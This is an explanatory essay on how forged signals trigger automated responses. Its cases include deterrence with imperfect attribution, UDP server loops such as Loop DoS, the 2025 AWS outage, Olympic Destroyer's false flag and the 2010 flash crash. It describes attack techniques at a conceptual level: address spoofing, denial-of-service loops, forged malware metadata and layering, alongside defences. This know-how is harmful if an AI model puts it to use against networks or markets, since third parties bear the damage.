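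The experiment had a real outsider but no false signal, so it meets only part of the outside-input condition. People made every choice, so no response was automatic. The two members of each pair chose only once and at the same time, so there was no closed loop or persistence.

### Deciding whom to punish

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, studied a defender who has to work out who attacked. Several possible attackers may get a chance to strike. The defender then sees imperfect evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Retaliating brings a benefit of $y$, but costs 1 if the target turns out to be innocent. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability $\beta$, retaliation pays when

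$$y > 1 - \beta$$

With $y = 1/4$, the defender has to be more than 75% sure.

The defender can make three kinds of error, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each:

- In a *false alarm*, the defender perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.
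- In a *detection failure*, the defender misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
- In a *misidentification*, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Department of Defense attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

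The payroll company in the invented example misidentified its attacker, since the forged kilobyte was a real attack sent under a false name. If a spoofer fakes the attack itself, the mistake is a false alarm.

Possible attackers affect each other even if they have no contact. If North Korea attacks more often, a defender will suspect it more, and everyone else less, after any unexplained attack. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more too. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky says that a country that always retaliates against Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

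Baliga and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the best state for an attacker to impersonate is one whose own attacks are frequent, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and trace. Being easy to trace makes the forged evidence more convincing. When such a state attacks, the evidence usually points to it, so a defender who finds evidence pointing to it has good reason to believe it. By US accounts, Russian hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics and have used Iranian tools in the Middle East.

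This strategy becomes less effective as more attackers use it. If enough of them make their attacks look Chinese, evidence that points to China stops being convincing. Baliga and colleagues suggest that this is a key reason the United States has been so reluctant to retaliate for attacks that appear to come from China.

The impersonator in this theory wants to escape punishment and gains nothing if the defender punishes someone else. A spoofer who wants to start a fight needs the defender to retaliate against the innocent party. Both have reason to impersonate someone the defender already suspects, but the spoofer fails if the defender is too unsure to act.

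Artificial intelligence may make impersonation easier. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, set up AI agents to imitate five known state hacking groups and judged the imitations close enough to pass for the real groups. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves the overall effect open, since AI may also help investigators sift large amounts of evidence. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that identify, with 90% to 92% accuracy, which of 15 AI models is behind an attack. But two enemies can use the same model, so identifying the model does not reveal who launched the attack.

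### When better detection makes things worse

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender can't tell who carried them out. Baliga and colleagues show this using an example with invented numbers, in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked, and at first it misses a third of each country's attacks. The rest of Israel's attacks look Israeli. Of all Saudi attacks, a third look Israeli and a third are unmistakably Saudi. Israel takes 80% of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%, so an attack that looks Israeli really is Israeli 76% of the time, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

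Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for those, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every chance. More Saudi attacks now look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62%. It stops retaliating for those too, and Israel also starts attacking at every chance. Iran now detects more attacks than before but retaliates for none of them.

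Stronger evidence can also make an attack more likely. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and can sometimes find it after an attack. If an apparent attack then comes from North Korean servers without the snippet, a false alarm seems more likely than it did before the discovery, so the United States is less willing to retaliate. In Baliga and colleagues' example, North Korea's probability of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

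Both results require the attackers to know what the defender can detect. A defender that improves its detection secretly can only gain. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because each remaining alarm is better evidence of a real attack.

### When to hold back

A defender can deter more attacks by committing to a policy in advance, though the best policy sometimes involves less retaliation after weak evidence. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a defender who decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is strong or weak. A defender who commits in advance does best by retaliating 75% of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, and attacks fall. With fewer real attacks, a larger share of weak signals are false alarms, so retaliating after them would mostly punish the innocent.

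Baliga and colleagues criticise a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. Under the proposal, a server's location would be enough to trigger punishment, though it is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. The payroll company's program acts on even weaker evidence, a sender address.

*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found that announcing a capacity to retaliate sometimes deters an attacker, but that in one equilibrium the defender gains by luring the attacker into attacking more.

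None of this covers a full exchange, because the attackers in the 2020 model never respond to retaliation. Baliga and colleagues sketch an extension in which attacked countries can respond. A wrongly blamed country may hit back if it can tell who hit it, and the conflict can spread. Otherwise it may do nothing, so misattribution could stop the conflict from spreading. Misattribution can't do this in the freight and payroll example, because the freight company's program correctly identifies its attacker.

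### What a fixed response rule leaves out

Both theories assume that people ask why they are seeing a signal. In the conflict game, B works out what the provocateur stood to gain. In the deterrence model, the defender trusts a clue less when many attackers have reason to fake it. A program with a fixed response rule does neither, so it responds to each forged packet the same way, even if all the earlier ones were exposed as forgeries.

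Open provocation, such as a public speech, would not affect the payroll company's program, which responds only to traffic that looks like an attack. An outsider has to supply that traffic to provoke it, so a forged input is more useful than a message under the outsider's own name.

Programs that follow a fixed rule can also escalate when their owners would not. Provocation fails between people whose actions are strategic substitutes, because the threatened side backs down. But two programs that answer every attack with one twice as large will keep escalating even if both owners would rather back down, because the programs' rules don't depend on what the owners stand to gain or lose.

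A fixed rule lets its owner commit to retaliation in advance, which deters attackers who expect to suffer it themselves. A spoofer expects the retaliation to fall on somebody else, so the more reliably a program retaliates, the more useful it is to the spoofer.

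## Forged messages and automated responses in computer networks

The closest real match to the freight and payroll example is a pair of internet servers that endlessly answer each other's error messages. Pan and colleagues searched for such pairs in January 2024. These servers have no feature for attacking anyone, but two of them can create a loop just by replying to messages they should ignore.

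### Why an error answers an error

All the servers in the study use UDP, a simple method of carrying messages over the internet. The sender of a UDP message can put any return address on it, and the server replies to that address without checking it. TCP, the main alternative, requires both sides to exchange a few messages before sending any data. A forger usually can't complete this exchange because the replies go to the real owner of the address.

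When a server receives a message it can't interpret, it can ignore the message or send back an error. The error is useful if the message was a faulty request from a user's computer. But if the message came from another server, that server receives an error that needs no reply. A well-written server discards it, while a badly written one treats it as a faulty request and sends back another error. If both servers are badly written, the exchange never ends by itself, and the hop counter on each packet doesn't stop it.

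Pan and colleagues studied three widely used protocols, which are agreed sets of rules for exchanging messages. DNS finds the internet address for a name, NTP sets clocks, and TFTP transfers files. The standards for all three tell servers not to answer errors or other servers' replies, but some programmers ignored this advice, and the standards do not always cover how to handle meaningless data. The TFTP standard explicitly rules out acknowledging error messages, yet in all nine TFTP loops the team found, servers answered error messages with more error messages.

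Some DNS loops contain no error messages. One faulty type of server treats another server's answer as a question, looks up the name in it, and sends an answer back.

A few older protocols have the problem by design. In 1996 the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of computer security problems, warned about two services called echo and chargen. Echo returns whatever it receives, and chargen responds to any message with a string of characters. If someone connects the two, echo returns each string to chargen, which responds with another. The centre had received reports of programs that launched this attack and noted that the attacker needed no account on either machine. Its main advice was to switch off both services, which it believed hardly anyone needed. In 2024, Pan and colleagues scanned the internet and got replies from 52,707 echo servers and 22,576 chargen servers.

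### How the researchers found the loops

The team started with about two million known DNS servers, which make roughly two trillion pairs, too many to test them all. Instead, they learned each server's response rule separately and then worked out which rules would make two servers keep replying to each other.

The researchers wrote 25 test messages for DNS, 30 for NTP and 23 for TFTP, many of them errors or malformed requests that a correct server should not answer. The DNS servers sent back 327,841 different replies. Most differed only in details that had no effect, such as a serial number, so the researchers grouped replies with the same meaning and kept the 90 groups that each contained replies from more than 10,000 servers. They then sent up to five samples from each group to every server. This produced a table for each server showing which kind of reply it gives to each kind of message.

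The tables can be drawn as a map in which each point is a group of messages, and an arrow runs from one point to another if some server answers a message from the first group with one from the second. Two servers can form a loop if their replies, taken in turn, follow a path of arrows back to its starting point. A search for all such paths of up to four arrows took less than ten seconds.

A predicted loop might fail in practice, for example because a server limits how many messages it will answer from one address. The team therefore tested 100 server pairs from each loop in the three modern protocols, and 1,000 pairs for each of six older ones. It relayed the messages through its own computer, so it could stop the exchange at any time and didn't have to forge anyone's address. A pair using a modern protocol counted as a loop if it exchanged more than 25 messages.

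| Protocol | Servers that might loop | Test pairs that looped | Estimated vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 140,334 | 70% | 98,000 |
| NTP | 86,469 | 95% | 82,000 |
| TFTP | 22,518 | 85% | 19,000 |
| Six older protocols | 123,600 | 78% | 97,000 |

The last column adds up to the published figure of about 296,000. That figure is probably too low, because the team multiplied the number of servers by the success rate for pairs, and a pair fails if either server is unreachable. For example, if 84% of DNS servers worked and the rest had gone offline, only about 70% of random pairs would pass.

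Pan and colleagues trace two of the loops, involving about 98,700 of the DNS addresses, mainly to Iran's censorship equipment rather than to faulty servers at those addresses. The equipment watches traffic and injects a false answer when it detects a banned name in either a question or an answer. When the team sent a test message to every address in three large Iranian blocks, it got replies from 98% of the addresses, though only about 6% were on a list of known DNS servers. An engineer at the other end of such a loop would see a stream of messages from an Iranian address whose owner might not run a server.

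### How long a loop lasts

A test of 25 messages takes about eight seconds at the team's limit of three messages per second, so the description of the loops as "infinite" is a deduction from the response rules. It holds only if the network never loses a message. The trade publication SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' advice that any packet loss ends a loop, and the attacker must then restart it.

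If the network loses one message in a thousand, the loop gain is slightly below one, and an ordinary loop lasts a thousand messages on average. That is about 25 seconds if a round trip takes 50 milliseconds. With 100-byte messages, a single loop carries only two kilobytes a second in each direction, so an attacker who wants to overload a large link has to start a great many loops. An overloaded link starts dropping messages, and dropping a message from an ordinary loop ends that loop.

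This protection fails when a server sends several replies to each message. The team found such servers, including about 1,900 running chargen. Most sent between two and nine replies, and some sent dozens or hundreds. If one server in a pair doubles the messages and the other returns each one, the loop gain is two, so twenty round trips turn one message into about a million. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, that takes one second.

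Dark Reading's *300K Internet Hosts at Risk for 'Devastating' Loop DoS Attack* quotes the researchers as saying that these loops survive packet loss unless defenders drop all traffic. That is roughly right for the worst servers. If a server sends $m$ replies, its partner sends one, and each message has a probability $q$ of getting lost, the loop gain is

$$m(1-q)^2$$

With $m = 2$, losing 30% of messages brings the gain just below one, so the loop dies out. With $m = 100$, the loop dies out only if the network loses more than 90% of messages. Pan and colleagues inferred that these loops could grow exponentially, but they did not set one off between live servers, where it could have caused real damage.

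The 2024 tests meet the conditions of automatic response and closed loop, and the exchange continued for as long as the team allowed. The researchers supplied the outside input themselves, without forging an address. Christian Rossow, one of the three researchers, says in *Loop DoS*, a March 2024 announcement from their research centre, CISPA, that as far as they knew nobody had yet carried out the attack. The 1996 warning is better evidence that attackers use loops because it reports working attack programs, and such an attack meets all four conditions. In both cases the servers' owners are not in conflict, and an ordinary loop stays at the same strength instead of escalating.

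### Fixing the servers or stopping the forgery

Most of the loops would disappear if servers never answered errors, but Pan and colleagues showed why some would remain. On their own machines, they got a DNS server and a TFTP server, both with default settings, into an endless exchange. Neither program could recognise the other's errors as errors, because they were in another protocol's format. A stricter rule, never to reply to malformed messages, also breaks this loop, but then an honest user with a faulty program gets no hint about what went wrong.

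A server can also check the sender's port, a number that identifies the program on the sending machine. Ordinary users' programs normally pick a high number at random, while servers use a fixed one, such as 53 for DNS. A request from another server's fixed port is suspicious, and ignoring it breaks the loop. But some time servers legitimately contact each other this way, so the rule would block their requests too.

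Either fix requires someone to update the servers, and it is often unclear who that is. The researchers could not yet identify the product behind about 80% of the vulnerable systems, according to their advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek. Zyxel, a maker of network equipment, confirmed that some of its discontinued products were affected and would get no patch. Some of the NTP loops probably come from software whose makers fixed this fault in 2009. Shadowserver (2023), an organisation that warns network owners about exposed machines, sent out lists of vulnerable servers and asked the recipients what the machines were.

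*Source-address validation* blocks messages with forged sender addresses. An internet provider knows which addresses its customers hold, so it can drop any outgoing message with somebody else's address in the sender field. In the invented example, this check would have stopped the forged kilobyte at the outsider's provider, and neither company's program would have been triggered. The payroll company could not have made this check as easily, because a real message from the freight company might reach it by many routes. It could only have rejected outside messages that carried its own addresses. The *Loop Denial-of-Service (DoS) Report*, a page from the Irish government's cyber security centre (NCSC Ireland), recommends filtering both incoming and outgoing messages.

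According to a 2019 study that Pan and colleagues cite, more than 21% of the networks examined did not filter outgoing messages. An attacker needs only one machine on one unfiltered network to start loops between servers anywhere. Operators have little reason to hurry to install the filter, because it mostly protects other people's networks.

Once a loop is running, NCSC Ireland advises the owner of a server to limit its traffic, block messages between the two services or, as a last resort, take the server offline. The owner should then contact the other server's operator to coordinate a response, according to the same advice. A phone call would also have shown the two companies that each had a log in which the other appeared to be at fault.

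### Automatic blocking

Many defences automatically block an address when an attack seems to come from it, so an attacker who forges the source address can choose whom the defence blocks. For example, if an outsider attacks a payroll company using the forged address of the company's bank, the company's program blocks the bank.

Blocking adds no hostile traffic, so it is much less likely than a counterattack to start a loop. The bank's computers stop getting replies, and an exchange could begin only if they reacted to the silence, for instance by resending the same request repeatedly. But the damage from one forgery can last for days, until someone notices the block and removes it. The case meets the outside-input condition and has one automatic responder, but no closed loop.

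A defence can resist forged addresses by blocking an address only after it has completed a full two-way connection. This doesn't protect an innocent party whose computer an intruder has taken over, since the attack then does come from that computer.

A system can also block legitimate users when the false signal comes from one of its own parts. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a large outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business on 19 and 20 October 2025. For almost three hours, customers could not open or read support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account information was returning invalid responses, which caused the site to block legitimate users. The designers had prepared for that program failing to respond, but not for it returning wrong responses.

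### Automatic counterattack

MonsterMind, a program that Edward Snowden described in 2014, would have fired back at the source of an attack as well as blocking it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, it would have constantly monitored traffic for patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks. Snowden asked "What happens next?" if someone in China made an attack appear to come from Russia and the program fired back at a Russian hospital.

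Snowden also said that the program would need access to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, a report from the news agency AFP, quotes his argument that the agency could identify malicious traffic only by analysing all traffic. Even that would not establish who sent the malicious traffic, because a message with a forged address looks the same to a monitor at the border as a genuine one from that address.

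In its opening sentence, AFP attributes the disclosure to a leaked document, while the Monitor attributes it to interviews with Snowden. The NSA declined to comment.

Snowden's scenario has only one automatic responder, set off by an outside input. The hospital would not retaliate, so any further escalation would depend on the Russian government, and probably on people. For two systems to escalate against each other at machine speed, Russia would need its own MonsterMind. A counterattack might also do more damage than intended, as even a deliberate operation did in 2012. Snowden told *Wired* that the NSA tried to break into a major Syrian internet router that year and disabled it by mistake, temporarily crippling internet access in the country.

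### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 US Defense Department systems, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that published records of the investigation. Baliga and colleagues cite the case, which investigators code-named Solar Sunrise, as a misidentification. People, rather than automated systems, handled the response. Investigators found that the intruders had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf at the time in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections, so both the route and the timing suggested that Iraq was responsible.

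In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, Kozaryn (1998) reported Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre's account of the following weeks. Officials were particularly worried that the break-ins were connected with the Gulf operation. After about a week they thought ordinary hackers were probably responsible, though the overseas link kept them from being sure. They had seriously suspected Iraq, but in Hamre's account they never concluded that it was responsible.

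The investigators used the time to collect evidence missing from the first traces. Harvard, whose systems the intruders had also touched, handed over records on 13 February. The owner of another computer told Air Force investigators that someone had used it to get into military machines, and supplied its logs. According to an FBI document in the National Security Archive collection, a court-ordered wiretap helped justify searches of two homes in California on 25 February. Two teenagers confessed in front of their parents and gave information about an older teenager in Israel who had been guiding them.

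Within seconds of the first alarm, a program that attacked the nearest visible source could have hit Emirnet, or the private computer whose owner was trying to help. Preparations for a war were under way, and people in the region might well have mistaken an attack on Emirnet for the start of the war.

Waiting was also risky, because a response could have come too late if Iraq had been responsible. The intrusions continued for more than three weeks while the investigators worked, and the Pentagon moved to 24-hour shifts. The National Security Archive quotes CIA director George Tenet's testimony that the intruders reached logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military needs to deploy its forces.

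Solar Sunrise meets only one of the four conditions, outside input, and only in part. The teenagers were outsiders to the dispute and used other people's computers to hide, but there is no evidence in the records that they were trying to look Iraqi. There was no automatic response and no loop, since Iraq had nothing to react to.

### Olympic Destroyer

In 2018, malicious software with a deliberate false trail hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, just before the opening ceremony. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* cites media reports that the software shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games website. Analysts at several companies noticed similarities to the work of Chinese hacking groups and of Lazarus, a group that investigators link to North Korea.

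The best clue was a hidden record in the part of the software that erased files. Microsoft's programming tools leave such a record in the programs they build, listing the tools used. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that this record was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program. Its analysts spotted the match on 13 February but did not announce a culprit, because the match "seemed too good to be true".

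The analysts then compared the record with the program that contained it. The record listed tools from Visual Studio 6, a product of the 1990s, but the program had start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the record from Lazarus. The analysts also found another version of the eraser, apparently built in a hurry just after the attack, whose record was genuine, seemingly because the attackers forgot to forge it.

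Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, also did not say who was responsible. The code resembled the work of several unrelated groups, and the company's analysts thought this might be a sign of a false flag. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) lists the Olympics among the officers' targets. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment alleges that the officers wrote the code to look like Lazarus's. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law, records that Britain blamed Russia in the same month.

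If the charges are right, Olympic Destroyer fully meets the outside-input condition, because a third party forged evidence against North Korea. It meets none of the other conditions. A program that identified attackers by this record alone would have blamed Lazarus on the first day, and if it could also have counterattacked, the forger would have determined its target.

Time mattered less here than in Solar Sunrise. The analysts distrusted the match as soon as they found it, because they wondered why such careful attackers would leave so clear a clue. Their test only compares two parts of the same file, so a program written beforehand could run it in moments. But the attackers could then have forged something the program did not check.

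### Overloads that outlast their cause

Automated systems can also keep each other overloaded when nobody is attacking. Retries are a common cause of *metastable failures*, which are overloads that continue after their original trigger is gone.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 700. The customers' programs wait one second for an answer. If none comes, they send the request again, up to three more times. A short fault leaves 1,500 requests waiting, and the server works through them in order. A new request now waits a second and a half, but the program that sent it sends another after one second. Soon every request is arriving four times, which makes 2,800 a second. The queue keeps growing, and the server spends all its time answering requests that have already expired.

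Repairing the fault does not clear the queue. Before the fault, the server ran comfortably with 700 new requests a second. Now that each request arrives four times, it can catch up only if new requests fall below 250 a second. Otherwise an engineer has to empty the queue or stop the retries. The server and its customers have two stable states, like the pair of programs that stay silent until a forgery sets them off.

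The AWS outage in October 2025 included a failure of this kind, though a different fault started the outage. AWS uses an automated system to maintain the address records through which customers reach DynamoDB, one of its databases. One program writes plans for these records, and three copies of another program apply them independently. Before starting, each copy checks that its plan is newer than the one in place.

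On the night of 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly. A second copy finished installing a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy, relying on a check it had made long before, then replaced the new plan with its old one. The second copy deleted that plan as out of date, which emptied the region's main address record and left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, although each had followed its rule. As in the arms race with a reaction lag, the failure came from acting on outdated information, but it happened once and was not a loop.

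Engineers restored the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began, but customers still could not start new virtual machines, the rented computers that AWS runs for them. A management program has to renew a lease with every physical server before it can place new machines there, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

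AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. AWS engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the program, which emptied its queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the engineers removed the original cause.

The delay then produced false signals elsewhere. Newly started machines came into service before their network settings had reached them, so the automatic checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, sometimes reported healthy equipment as failed. The checking system took that equipment out of service and put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching added to the checking system's load and delayed its checks, which caused another automatic mechanism to withdraw more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned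 that mechanism off, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

The outage met the conditions of automatic response and persistence. It also had closed loops, although the lease program was mostly adding to its own queue and no two systems were retaliating against each other. It had no outside input, but an outsider could perhaps supply one. A brief disturbance can start a metastable failure, and a burst of forged requests might fill a queue as well as a fault does.

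After the outage, AWS switched off the automation for DynamoDB's address records worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when its checks fail. If engineers set the cap low enough, a false report of failure could still take some healthy machines out of service, but not enough to overload the rest.

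## False orders, false news and false prices in automated markets

Trading programs react to prices and displayed orders, and rarely send each other messages. Every trade changes both prices and orders, so each program's trades affect what all the others observe. A false order, news report or price can therefore set off many programs at once. The most closely studied case of trading programs pushing each other to an extreme is the crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast.

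### Order books and the traders who fill them

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $10.00, for 300 shares, and the next is $9.99. Someone who sells 500 shares at once gets $10.00 for the first 300 and $9.99 for the rest, and the price falls by a cent. If there were offers to buy only 50 shares at each price, the same sale would push the price down by nine cents. Traders call a market *liquid* when its book holds enough orders to absorb a sale without much change in price.

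*Market makers* supply many of these orders. They offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, and they earn the difference. They try to hold little of what they trade, because the price may move against them. *High-frequency traders* use programs that buy and sell many times a second, and they also end the day holding very little.

The 2010 crash began in the market for the *E-mini*, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract represented about $55,000 of shares. The contract traded on a single electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago, where everyone could see the size of the orders at the ten nearest prices on each side, but not who had placed them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses confidential records that identify the accounts. It classes 179 of the 15,422 accounts that traded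 the contract that day as market makers and 16 as high-frequency traders. Those 16 had done about a third of all trading over the previous three days, and no rule required them to stay in the market when prices fell.

### 6 May 2010

Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a reconstruction of the day that September. MarketWatch ran an edited version as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. New York time, offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

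At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time.

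The rule used trading volume as a sign that other people wanted to buy. But volume also rises when traders buy contracts and immediately resell them, and the program then sells faster into a market with no new buyers. For this small feedback loop to grow without outside help, each contract the program sold would have to generate more than 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, since 9% of 11 is just under one. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether it did, because much of the trading that afternoon would have happened anyway.

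High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts, building a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and the price fell by 3%. There were still too few long-term buyers, so the high-frequency traders' programs began selling to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, and by the end there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level.

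At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price stabilised soon afterwards and rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

CME Group defended the big sale as legitimate hedging that made up less than 9% of trading while it ran. That share is a poor measure of the sale's effect, because the program was set to sell about 9% of trading volume, however high or low that was. A better comparison is with other investors who were reducing their holdings. Together with the program, they sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and 2:45, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of those sales, more than the entire 30,000-contract gap between the sellers and the long-term buyers.

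The sale contributed to the fall but can't explain it by itself. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, finishing at about 2:51, and the price rose throughout because there were now enough buyers.

### Ordinary rules under unusual conditions

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading much as they always did. In their simplified example, buyers will take only 100 more contracts at the best price on offer, 1,000 points, and more sellers are coming. Fast programs sell those 100 contracts and then offer to buy at the next price down, 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back a quarter of a point cheaper and earn $1,250. If it stops, they can usually buy back at 1,000 and lose nothing.

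On a calm day this only brings the price change forward by a few milliseconds. In a falling market it leaves the slower market makers holding contracts that have just lost value. They reduce their own offers, so the next price level has fewer orders and runs out sooner, which gives the fast programs another chance to do the same thing.

The trading records support the first part of this account. Over the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders did 34% of the selling that accepted existing offers to buy, but 55% of it when only the last 100 contracts at a price remained. The pattern was the same on 6 May, at 26% and 39%. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure how far this drove market makers away, because the CFTC cut off academics' access to the data after the first version of the paper came out.

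In the journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the fall as on the previous days. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 without passing most of it on. A tester watching their programs on an ordinary day would not have seen the danger, because the programs' behaviour hardly changed during the fall. But each sale then moved the price more, which increased the loop gain.

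Share trading broke down differently. Many firms' programs had stopped, as designed, when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Those people wondered whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about, and many kept their programs off. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder offers to buy, at prices nobody had expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

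The market lost buyers when firms individually chose to pause trading, but a pause that the exchange imposed on everyone seemed to bring them back. During the E-mini halt, traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place.

### Doubts about the five-second pause

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with allowing traders to supply the liquidity that led to the recovery, and the regulators took a similar view. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, were less sure. They examined every change to the order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that prices kept falling after the pause. Prices began to rise about 15 seconds later, at the same time as a change in one of the market's data feeds.

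This feed reported trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini. From 2:42:45, some dealers who traded the fund away from the exchanges were reporting their trades late. The rules did not require them to mark a trade as late until the delay reached 90 seconds. As a result, the feed jumped back and forth between current prices and old, higher ones. Aldrich and colleagues counted the quarter-seconds in which reported prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May and at most one on each of the other days they checked.

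A program that received these prices might well have stopped trading until they made sense again. The late reports stopped for about five seconds shortly after the E-mini resumed, and the market turned upwards only after that. The pause may have helped mainly by giving the dealers time to catch up. It is also possible that the late reports were only a symptom of very heavy trading and that no program reacted to them. Aldrich and colleagues leave both possibilities open because they did not know which feeds the programs used.

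For more than three minutes the market had a source of false prices, at the time when programs had the most reason to check their price data. Nobody suggested that the dealers were trying to deceive anyone.

### Navinder Sarao's orders

Five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, of helping to cause it with false orders. The judgment in *Sarao v The Government of the United States of America* (Gross, 2016) quotes the indictment's description of his alleged method, called *layering*. A trader places several large sell orders at different prices, intending to cancel them before anybody accepts. Others see what looks like heavy supply and expect the price to fall, so they sell or lower their own offers. The trader profits from the fall through separate, genuine trades.

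By the US account, Sarao's program typically placed orders for 2,400 contracts, 600 at each of the fourth to seventh price levels from the front of the order book. It moved the orders with the market so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. In a 2009 email to a programmer, Sarao wrote, "If I am short I want to spoof it down". In another he complained of "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning that others were trading against orders he had not wanted filled.

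Such orders are spoofed inputs in the wider sense. The dispute over the crash was about how much difference they made.

The CFTC alleged that on 6 May Sarao's orders put $170 million to more than $200 million of persistent downward pressure on the E-mini. For a time they made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders and were almost as large as all the buy orders combined. The CFTC's expert, the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, analysed Sarao's trading records, and the CFTC relied on his declaration to argue that the layering program had contributed to the crash, according to Lofchie in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. In the prosecution's account, the price typically fell while the program was running and rebounded when it stopped. At the extradition hearing in London, a lawyer for the US called the market "bubbling hot" that day and Sarao "one of the significant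 heat sources", NDTV reported. The US also put his profit for the day at nearly $880,000, according to Fox News' *British trader accused in flash crash case appears in court*.

This is good evidence that Sarao deceived other traders and made money from it, but weaker evidence that his orders caused the crash. The market could have been falling for other reasons and attracted him because he profited from falls. His orders would then have coincided with the crash without causing it.

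The defence called Lawrence Harris, a former chief economist of the SEC. Purdy's (2016) ruling in *The Government of the United States of America v Navinder Singh Sarao* quotes his view that the main cause was an inexperienced trader at the mutual fund, who used software that created "a feedback loop that was destructive". Harris also said that Sarao's orders were real opportunities to trade and could not compel anyone to act. That is true, but a false signal doesn't need to compel anyone if other programs have a rule for responding to it. More damagingly for the defence, Purdy found that Harris had not examined any of Sarao's trading data, so his evidence was about how crashes usually happen and he could not say from the records what Sarao's orders did.

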